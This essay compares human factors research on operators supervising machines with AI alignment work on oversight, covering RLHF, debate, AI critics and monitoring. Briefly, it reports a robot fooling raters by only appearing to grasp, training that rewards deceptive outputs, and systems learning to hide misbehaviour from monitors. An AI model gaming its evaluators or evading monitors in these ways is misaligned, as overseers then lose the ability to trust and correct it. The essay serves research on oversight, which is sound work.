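# What AI alignment research has taken from human factors work on oversight, and what it has ignored

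## What do the two fields mean by oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person judges, corrects or approves what an AI system produces or does. Human factors and AI alignment came to study it in different ways. Human factors, the study of how people perform when they operate or supervise machines and of how to design for them, began in military psychology in the 1940s. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, developed alongside it. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, is much younger. Its researchers needed human judgements as a training signal, and then had to ask what happens to that signal once a system can do work its judges cannot check.

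### From radar watch to the office computer

Psychologists at Cambridge University's Applied Psychology Unit began work on aircraft and armoured-vehicle equipment in 1939, according to a history published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). One of them, Norman Mackworth, was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he studied the operators' working conditions and then reproduced their essential features in a laboratory. An observer watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

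In the United States, much of the early work concerned the cockpit. After a series of runway crashes of B-17 bombers, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that pilots were confusing the controls for the flaps and the landing gear, which were close together and similar in shape. In May 1945 a Psychology Branch opened at Wright Field, Ohio, under Paul Fitts (*50 Years of Human Engineering*, an Air Force history). Two years later Fitts and Richard Jones reviewed 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. Investigators had blamed such errors on the pilot. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) says Fitts and Jones instead attributed them to a mismatch between how other people assumed the work would go and how it actually went.

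Grudin (2005), in *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction*, points out that this early research dealt with people who had no choice about the machine they used, such as a pilot flying the plane he was given. HCI developed around the managers and professionals who had computers on their desks in the 1980s but no background in computing. The fields overlapped at the start. A 1982 conference that HCI researchers count as their own was called *Human Factors in Computing Systems*, and its programme, as listed on the bibliographic site rankdblp, included a paper on displays for nuclear control rooms and another on learning to use a word processor. Control rooms, where operators watch a plant that mostly runs itself, became a standard setting for research on supervision.

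What these fields measure is the person's performance. Suppose a programmer reviews changes written by a coding agent, an AI system that writes, edits and runs code. Her hit rate is the share of faulty changes she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes she flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, which entered vigilance research in the early 1960s, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe in *The vigilance decrement*, separates two things that a hit rate mixes together. One is sensitivity, written d′: how well she can tell faulty from sound. The other is her criterion, meaning how much suspicion she needs before she speaks up. In the simplest version,

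d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.1. A reviewer who flags only 50% of the faulty changes, and just under 2% of the sound ones, has the same d′. The more reluctant reviewer lets through far more faults, but she can tell good code from bad equally well, so training her to recognise bugs would be an odd remedy.

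Researchers measure workload by asking people how hard pressed they felt, or by adding a side task and recording how much their performance on it drops. They measure trust with questionnaires, or by recording whether people follow the machine when it is right and when it is wrong. Automation bias is following the machine instead of checking for oneself. Studies of AI advice usually compare the accuracy of the person alone with that of the person and the AI together.

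In this tradition, "oversight" now tends to have a specific meaning. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use it to mean watching a running system for failures and stepping in. They adopt four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour (which a tired person may lack), and the motivation to do the job properly. They also gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

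### Training on human ratings

Alignment researchers meet the overseer earlier in a machine's life. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and for most tasks worth doing nobody can write that reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply it by comparing examples. Their procedure runs in a loop:

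1. The system acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. A person, whom the paper calls the "human overseer", watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total score R, and the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal scores give 50%; a lead of 2 points gives 88%.
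4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to earn higher predicted scores, and new clips go to the person.

The method was attractive because it required little human time. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of a person's time while the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. Developers of language models adopted the same method, with written answers in place of clips, and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

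It fails when raters cannot tell good work from work that looks good. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". One solution checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. It is short and reads well, but it also allows files in a folder called "/safedir_private". If the programmer does not know about this flaw, she may well prefer that version to a clumsier one that is secure. The reward model then learns to score such code highly, and training yields more of it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that raters who cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

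Christiano and colleagues did allow for human error by assuming that raters answer at random on 10% of comparisons. Random errors average out over thousands of comparisons, but errors from a blind spot that most raters share do not, and the reward model cannot distinguish them from preferences. OpenAI saw a small case of this in the same project, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which Fitts would have recognised as a repair to the display.

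### Scalable oversight and its methods

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the phrase "scalable oversight" to the field, using it to describe a shortage of human time. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. Training therefore has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass those by hiding the mess. Most of the proposed remedies were ways to use less human time. In one, the robot receives its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, say a random 10%, and must learn to predict it for the rest. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) explained that asking people too often "would be annoying".

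Six years later, the problem was that overseers lacked skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Giving a judge more time does not make up for missing knowledge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, which leaves people out of the definition. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap widens, so they do not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

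Debate is the best-known method. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner, the one that said the most true and useful things. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. In the programmer's case, one AI calls the file function safe and its opponent answers with the path "/safedir_private/keys", so she has only one line to check.

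Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory. If a judge can only run quick checks (technically, those that take polynomial time), a single answer with supporting evidence lets it settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. Two perfect debaters let the same judge settle questions in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also covers perfect play in games of limited length. A debate follows only one branch of a huge tree of arguments, but strong opponents will have picked the branch that matters. The judge in the proof, though, is an algorithm, so it checks the last statement as thoroughly as the first.

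Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for debate. The judge talks to a single AI, which is assigned one answer to argue for, and that answer is correct only half the time. The coding agent, for example, might have to defend the file function whether or not it is secure. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone adviser knows more than the person judging it and may be arguing for something false. In both set-ups the judge can be a person or a language model, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses both kinds of judge to compare debate with consultancy on disputed claims about COVID-19.

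AI critics are models that point out flaws in other models' work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained critics on summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained them on code, and their critic attached a comment to the "/safedir" check explaining why it was insecure. Critics also report bugs that do not exist, so a person still has to judge their comments. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took around fifty minutes over a typical example, whereas judging a pair of robot clips in 2017 took a few seconds.

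Sandwiching is a way to test any of these methods. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians look at it only afterwards. The design depends on participants who lack the skill, so Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five people on each of their two tasks for beating the model unaided.

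It is doubtful that much of this has reached working practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, and no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code.

### Rating, approving and monitoring

"Oversight" covers at least three jobs, and the programmer may do all of them in a week.

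A person rating outputs for training sees finished work, perhaps two versions of a file function side by side, and decides which is better. If she is wrong, nothing breaks immediately, but her mistake goes into the reward model and may later show up in code written for other people.

Approving actions is a different experience. The agent is working on her own project when it stops to ask whether it may delete a folder of old downloads. She sees one command and perhaps a line of explanation, and she says yes or no. If she approves by mistake, the files are gone. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a system may need to take too many actions for a person to check, or take them too fast, so it has to judge well which ones are risky enough to ask about. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes a useful distinction between how to oversee and when. Debate and critics address "how", while a rule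 for when the agent must stop and ask addresses "when".

A person monitoring an agent watches a log as it works and decides whether to step in, without being asked for a decision. Doing nothing is also a decision, though the person may not notice making it. Faas and colleagues have this kind of oversight in mind, and it is close to what Mackworth's observers did. Shah and colleagues distinguish monitoring from amplified oversight, which is part of training. They count monitoring among the defences meant to limit the harm if training has failed and the model is misaligned.

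Scalable oversight research has mostly been about rating, and classic human factors research mostly about monitoring. The two fields also deal with different kinds of machine. The hand of Mackworth's clock made its double jumps on a schedule that didn't depend on which ones the observer had missed. An autopilot, too, usually behaves the same from one day to the next, so a researcher can measure how often it errs and design the display, the training and the length of the shift around that rate. A system in training, however, changes in response to its overseer. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a paper on RLHF, explains that if an AI can do bad things that look better to evaluators than they are, training can reward it for doing them. The faults that reach the programmer from a coding agent are then concentrated where she is least likely to look, so they are not a fair sample of the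 faults the agent might make.

The contrast is one of degree. A coding agent changes little between updates, so a programmer who approves its commands is in something like a pilot's position, at least until the developer trains the next version on the record of her approvals. Shah and colleagues warn that also using a monitor's output for training could lead the system to hide its bad behaviour rather than give it up.

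## How much human factors work does alignment research cite and test?

Alignment researchers have cited little human factors work. When they first looked outside machine learning, they drew mostly on the psychology of judgement, which studies, for example, why people misjudge odds or accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion. Later they began citing human-computer interaction (HCI) research on how people use advice from AI. Experiments on people are fairly common in work on debate and AI critics, but rare in AI safety research as a whole.

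The table compares the citations in four documents: the 2018 paper that proposed debate; Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a request for other fields to help with debate; Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues; and *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). "In passing" means that a document cites the work for a single point and does not build on it.

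| Document | Human factors | HCI | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate proposal, 2018 | None | None | Informal games |
| Irving and Askell, 2019 | None | In passing, for an experimental method | Informal debates |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | In passing, on trust and on layered defences | A basis for one part, on helping raters | None (a plan) |
| AISI, undated | None | None | None (an agenda) |

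The sample is small, and the documents are related. Irving co-wrote two of them, and AISI credits one of those two with inspiring its own list of problems about raters. Other groups may have read more widely.

### Psychology, but of a different kind

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that introduced the phrase "scalable oversight", has a section on other communities concerned with the safety of AI. The section includes praise for researchers on cyber-physical systems, who had formally verified the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, and also covers futurists and work on privacy, fairness and security. It does not mention human factors researchers, who had been studying pilots for seventy years by then.

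"AI safety via debate" (2018) draws on psychology. Seven of its 33 references deal with how people reason, and most of those concern belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. A judge with this bias will favour whichever AI argues for what she already thinks. Two of the seven look at reasoning in a hurry, including one whose title states that rapid responding increases belief bias. These two are the closest the list comes to the human factors study of workload. The paper's machine-learning experiment used an image classifier as the judge. The researchers' colleagues played human-only versions of the game informally, but proper experiments with biased human judges were left for later.

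Irving and Askell took up that job a year later. They argued that machine learning could not yet show whether people's answers would be good enough to train on, because no AI of the time could hold a real debate in ordinary language. They thought debate might amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. If she can follow an argument she could not have thought of, and will drop a bias once somebody points it out, debate should give her better answers than she could reach alone. If she instead likes having her prejudices confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm them, and she will do worse than if she had answered the question herself. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition, and said it was unclear whether people are above or below the threshold.

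"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposes experiments made up entirely of people, with two playing the AI debaters and a third judging. The method comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), where a hidden person in a "Wizard of Oz" study plays the part of a program that hasn't been built yet, so that designers can watch how users would treat it. The paper cites J. F. Kelley's 1983 work on the method, published in the proceedings of the conference on *Human Factors in Computing Systems*. The words "human factors" appear in the reference list only in the name of that conference.

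Their one change to the method is that the judge knows the debaters are people. This is harmless if the aim is to learn which rules of debate favour the truth, but it prevents the experiment from showing how far a judge defers to a machine because it is a machine, the subject of most research on automation bias.

### What the first human debates showed

Irving and Askell had already tried two versions. In the first, both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One debater tells the truth about it and the other lies. They argue by drawing rectangles on the picture, but the judge sees only the outlines. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel. Any other claim may be false. An honest player can push the liar into disagreeing about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel settles the dispute, and in informal play the honest player usually won.

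They did not trust this result much, for a reason familiar to experimental psychologists. A judge could give each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player would read them off, while the liar would have to invent them and would stumble. An AI might not stumble, in which case the game would show only that people are bad at lying quickly and would be weak evidence about debate.

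In the second version, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued in front of a lay judge. In the first such debate, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from the judge, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could not see the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions. Each debater could quote one true sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false. This time all the judges, including several who only read the finished transcript, identified the honest debater.

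Two debates prove nothing, as Irving and Askell said themselves, and both the topic and the rules changed between them. Still, the problem in the first debate is the kind human factors researchers look for. Everyone involved was competent, but the set-up prevented one person from seeing what another had failed to understand.

The paper also sets out seven questions for social scientists:

1. How good are people at judging debates without any training?
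2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training improve it?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer best?
6. Would restrictions on the debaters make debates easier to judge?
7. Do groups of judges do better than individuals?

A human factors researcher would find much of this familiar, since selecting people, training them and redesigning their task are the usual remedies in that field. None of the listed questions is about how a judge's work changes over a day, such as how well she performs on her two-hundredth debate or whether she checks less after a long run of honest answers. Yet Irving and Askell thought alignment might need tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. This would be repetitive inspection by a large workforce, but they cited no research on inspection.

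More than half of the paper's 58 references come from psychology, philosophy and the social sciences. Four are by Daniel Kahneman or Amos Tversky, who studied errors in intuitive judgement, and another four are by Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, or by Tetlock and colleagues. His "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals over several years, were the model for the "superjudges" that the researchers hoped to find or train. In a crowdsourcing study that the paper cites, pairs of workers who disagreed about an answer discussed it and could then change their minds. The paper lists experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as useful fields, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring ones. The list omits human factors and HCI, even though the paper borrows a method from HCI.

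This choice matters because Kahneman and Tversky's work helps predict which wrong answer will attract a person who is considering a question, but is less useful for predicting whether she will still be considering the questions late in the afternoon.

Results from either tradition also might not carry over directly, because ordinary psychology experiments rarely include an opponent who has practised on people like the subject and kept whatever worked. Irving and Askell wanted to know how well a judge does against debaters who have done this. An experiment with unpractised debaters could find that honesty wins, even if a more skilled liar would have won.

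### What became of the call

OpenAI, where both authors worked, published the appeal on 19 February 2019. In the accompanying post, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it was starting this research and hiring social scientists to do it full time. Some of its researchers had already helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and were still meeting with the participants.

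OpenAI ran at least some of the experiments, and AISI credits them with exposing two flaws in debate by 2020. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language and shifting the meaning of a word when an opponent challenged it. They could also win with long chains of plausible steps that contained an error the honest side could not find. Beth Barnes, who reported the results, called these obfuscated arguments. Researchers would probably not have found the first flaw from the complexity theory behind debate, because statements in that theory have one meaning. The human experiments therefore produced useful results quickly, even without drawing on human factors work.

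The follow-up was patchier. Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity. As Shah and colleagues explain it, a debater may at any point have the opponent's memory of the current argument erased, then ask whether some statement is true. An honest debater gives the same answer as before, but this may catch a liar who was adapting the story to the argument so far. Human debaters can't forget on command, so they can only roughly imitate the procedure. AISI points out that more recent human experiments, such as those of Michael and colleagues in 2023, left cross-examination out, and asks researchers to test whether it helps at all in experiments with people.

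### DeepMind's plan and its sources on trust

By 2025 at least one company's safety plan recognised a role for HCI. Shah and colleagues discuss raters working with AI assistants that point out flaws in an answer, and they treat designing this collaboration as an HCI problem, "a domain with a large body of existing research to draw on". Their main worry is over-reliance. If an assistant gives the rater an answer with a persuasive explanation, she may come to accept whatever it proposes, and her judgment then adds nothing.

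The plan cites nine works together on the question of what the assistant should show her. Seven date from 2019 or later and mostly concern AI advice. The other two are from the older literature on automation: a 1994 paper by John Lee and Neville Moray on operators' trust and self-confidence, and a 2004 paper by Lee and Katrina See in the journal *Human Factors* on designing for appropriate reliance. Both are central works on trust in automation, but the plan cites them in support of a single sentence and does not discuss their findings.

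A few other entries in the list, which runs to several hundred works, come from nearby: Nancy Leveson's book on engineering safer systems, Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI* and Stuart Card's textbook on the psychology of HCI. There is nothing by five of the people most associated with the supervision of machines:

- Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with its hardest part and less practice at it
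- Raja Parasuraman, known for his work on complacency
- Thomas Sheridan, who developed the idea of supervisory control
- Mica Endsley, who studied how operators keep track of what a system is doing
- Linda Skitka, an author of early experiments on automation bias

Shah and colleagues cite James Reason's 1990 paper on human failures in complex systems for "defense in depth", the idea that several imperfect barriers can together stop what any one of them would let through. Their barriers are ways of detecting misuse: probes that read a model's internal activity, classifiers, prompted language models and people who label conversations by hand. They write that combining these methods helps because the methods tend to fail in different cases. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, could undermine that assumption. If a reviewer sees that the classifier has marked a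 conversation as harmless and relies on that mark, she will tend to miss the same cases as the classifier, and the two barriers will give hardly more protection than one. Shah and colleagues compare people with the other methods on speed, where people do badly, and on how easily an attacker can exploit them, where people may do better. They do not discuss how many bad cases people catch.

The same pattern shows in the plan's review of other industries that monitor for misuse. The review covers cybersecurity, content moderation, financial crime and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These are sensible comparisons for an AI company because in all four, software raises alarms and people investigate some of them. The review leaves out aviation and industrial control rooms, where most of the research on human monitoring comes from. The plan draws on how the four industries divide work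 between people and software, but it does not examine how well the people do their share.

Shah and colleagues draw on Kahneman and Tversky again when they discuss the weaknesses of raters. They list effects of the order in which people see things, a preference for views like one's own, a tendency to agree, and several more. Their best-developed example is that reward models often score long answers too highly. One explanation is that informative answers happen to be longer. Another is that raters who are tired, or do not much care, use length as a sign of quality, and training on their ratings then teaches the system to write at length. This second explanation is a human factors hypothesis, since it predicts that the bias will grow over a shift and shrink with rest. Shah and colleagues cite no research on fatigue in this passage and propose no test.

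They also suggest dividing the rating work between people and an AI, giving each example to whichever is likely to judge it better. For this they cite recent studies of delegation. Human factors researchers call this question function allocation. In 1951 Paul Fitts, whose study of pilot errors helped found the field, published a well-known list of what people and machines each do better.

### The UK institute's questions

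AISI comes closest to asking what human factors researchers ask. Its agenda begins with systematic error by raters and lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes. AISI asks whether raters with AI help tend to ignore it or follow it uncritically, measured against the best they could do given how accurate the help is. This standard is demanding, but it is a good one because a rater who overrules an assistant half the time may be doing well or badly, depending on how often the assistant is wrong.

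Other questions in the agenda include whether training should give more weight to ratings that people feel sure of, and whether more time to reflect would help, given that each rater would then produce fewer ratings. According to the agenda, an ideal rater would decide quickly on very easy cases and also on very hard ones, where further thought is wasted. A further question is whether people do this when they judge AI outputs.

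The last part is about people who audit what AI systems have done. By default, such an auditor "might see a stream of data which is nearly all fine", and AISI expects this to make it hard to stay attentive enough to catch rare failures. It asks for ways to measure the problem and reduce it. Norman Mackworth set his observers almost the same task in the 1940s, and later researchers have spent decades measuring the problem and looking for ways to reduce it. The agenda cites none of them in this part. It recommends in general terms applying existing findings from cognitive science, and the studies it names are about pooling judgements, group discussion and how people choose questions.

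Auditors face some difficulties that radar operators did not. AISI mentions that auditors may not know the code they are reviewing, and that parts of the record may be too sensitive for them to see. Old research on watchkeeping will not settle how to handle a redacted log in an unfamiliar codebase, but it has already shown that attention lapses, so using it could save researchers from repeating that work.

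### Who does the judging in experiments

Citing a field and doing its kind of experiment are separate matters. Alignment researchers who work on debate and critics have tested people more often than their reference lists might suggest. Shah and colleagues review ten such studies published between 2022 and 2024, and in seven of them people did at least some of the judging:

- Saunders and colleagues, and McAleese and colleagues, gave people critiques written by a model.
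- Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two studies in which people both argued and judged, one with a single round of argument and one with two.
- Michael and colleagues also had human judges, and compared human debaters with GPT-4.
- Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue before both human judges and weaker models.
- David Rein had models debate about code in front of people with no coding experience.

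The remaining three, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues and by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, used models as judges throughout.

Most of the debate studies made the judge weaker than the debaters by letting only the debaters read a long text. The judge saw only short quotations from it, which the software had verified. Shah and colleagues note that this judge lacks information but can reason as well as ever, whereas an overseer of a very capable AI might also be unable to follow its reasoning. Using a weak model as the judge reproduces more of the gap between overseer and AI, but the model may judge so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

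Using model judges also let Kenton and colleagues cover a wider range of tasks and more variants of the method than the earlier studies. But because models don't get bored or tire over a shift, such studies can show whether a method helps a weaker reasoner without showing whether it helps a tired person.

Even the studies with human judges mostly vary the aid that judges get and keep the working conditions fixed. They compare debate with consultancy, or raters who have a critic with raters who do not, which is a reasonable way to choose between methods. A human factors experiment would more often keep the aid the same and vary how long people had been working, how often the aid was wrong or how rare the faults were. Irving and Askell gave their judges fifteen to twenty minutes for a debate, so it would take a different experiment to find out how judges perform after several hours.

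### Counts across the whole field

Studies of debate are a small part of AI safety research. Bibliometric studies, which classify papers in bulk, cover more of the field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences, seven on machine learning and language processing and three on ethics and society. Silva and Oduro were studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but their analysis also produced useful figures on method.

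A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It then reread the safety and ethics papers, dropped those that only mentioned the topic in passing, and recorded what methods and evidence the rest used. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The columns do not add up to 100% because a paper can use several methods.

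| Method or evidence | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Model internals | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| Attacks on models | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| Human studies | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Data from participants | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Auditing of a system | 0.4 | 4.9 |

About 24 safety papers in six years studied people, while the number of safety papers per year grew from 34 to 1,282. Ethics papers studied people about ten times as often.

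Part of the difference comes from subject matter. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers, and someone who studies the internal activity of a network may not need human participants. Scalable oversight is a fairer comparison, because the subject began with the limits of human judges. Silva and Oduro assign 113 papers to it but do not break down methods by topic. Even if all 24 human studies were about scalable oversight, only about a fifth of those 113 papers would present a human study in their abstracts, and the true share is presumably lower.

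The model classified papers from their abstracts alone, so a paper that recruited thirty judges but didn't mention them in its abstract would not count. The categories also lower the figure, because research on how people use explanations from ordinary AI systems would tend to fall under reliability and explanation, not safety. HCI researchers have run many experiments on that topic. Some of the best-known oversight studies may also be missing because they did not appear in conference proceedings. Rein's results, for instance, came out as an online postmortem.

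It is harder to tell how reliable the labels are. Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on samples of the papers, and the two models agreed well on which papers to keep as safety or ethics (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less well on whether the concern was central to a paper (0.46). The main table of agreement has no row for methods. Because the share is only 1.1%, a couple of dozen mislabelled papers could double it or reduce it to zero, though even the doubled share would be far below the one for ethics.

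Two other studies map the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller covered 6,442 papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh 3,555. Roytburg and Miller used networks of co-authors and defined safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro did, including robustness and explainability. Human oversight is among the concerns they found on both sides.

None of the three studies covers human factors journals, and Silva and Oduro also leave out CHI, the main HCI conference. The studies' counts can show that safety papers at machine learning conferences seldom present evidence from people, and that safety and ethics researchers form largely separate groups. They can't show how often alignment researchers cite human factors work, because abstracts don't include references. They also miss many of the human factors researchers who may have taken up the supervision of advanced AI, since those researchers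 would mostly publish in the omitted journals.

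## Do people notice when a usually reliable AI is wrong?

People often don't notice, even when they know the machine makes mistakes and have the means to catch them. Human factors researchers showed this in flight simulators in the 1990s. Alignment researchers have mostly tested cases where an adviser is wrong half the time and the judge has no reason to defer. They have only recently begun to test people on a model that is usually right.

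### Omission, commission and reasonable trust

Automation bias means relying on a machine instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, she acts on the machine's bad advice without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose the programmer reviews a file function with the help of an AI critic. If the critic does not comment on the insecure "/safedir" check and she approves the code for that reason, she has made an omission error. If the critic reports a bug that does not exist and she rewrites sound code, she has made a commission error.

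A person can follow a machine that turns out to be wrong without being biased. Suppose nine in ten of the functions a critic rates as safe are safe. A programmer notices an odd detail in one of them that is three times as common in unsafe functions as in safe ones. The odds that the function is safe drop from 9:1 to 3:1, so she should still think it is probably safe. She will be wrong about a quarter of such functions, and someone who saw only those cases might accuse her of trusting the critic too much. She would be biased if she never looked at the function, or if she looked and gave the detail too little weight. To show bias in an experiment, researchers therefore need a second source of information that the person knows to be better than the machine.

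Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. It can follow automation bias. The programmer may start with the critic's opinion of a function and then, when she does check, interpret the evidence in the critic's favour.

### The flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that met this condition. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

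The aid worked on 88 of the 100 events. It gave no message on six, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right, so the students had no good reason to follow the aid when another instrument contradicted it.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
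|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The scoring of missed events was lenient, because any response counted as noticing, but the same rule applied to both groups.

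The aid still improved the total score, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy may see no problem. On these figures, if people kept treating the aid the same way, it would stop helping once it failed on about a fifth of events. That calculation treats every error as equally bad, but an overseer whose job is to catch a rare and serious fault could miss it more often with an aid that raises her average accuracy.

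The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it to tell them when something had happened even though they believed it missed nearly one event in five. They did not put the attention they saved into flying, since their joystick tracking was no better than the other group's. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation cannot show which came first.

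Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. People may act before looking at anything else, or they may look and then discount what they see. Making people look helps only in the first case.

### Do experts do better?

Professionals do this too, not only students playing an unfamiliar game. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. When a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave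 the engine running.

Pilots may not know that they have skipped a check. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked pilots how they had made their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. An overseer's report that she checked something is therefore weak evidence that she did.

Radiologists can also be misled by an AI that has seemed reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3%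 and 45.5%. Experience gave some protection, but ten correct suggestions were enough to mislead people who could have read most of these images correctly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product misleads doctors.

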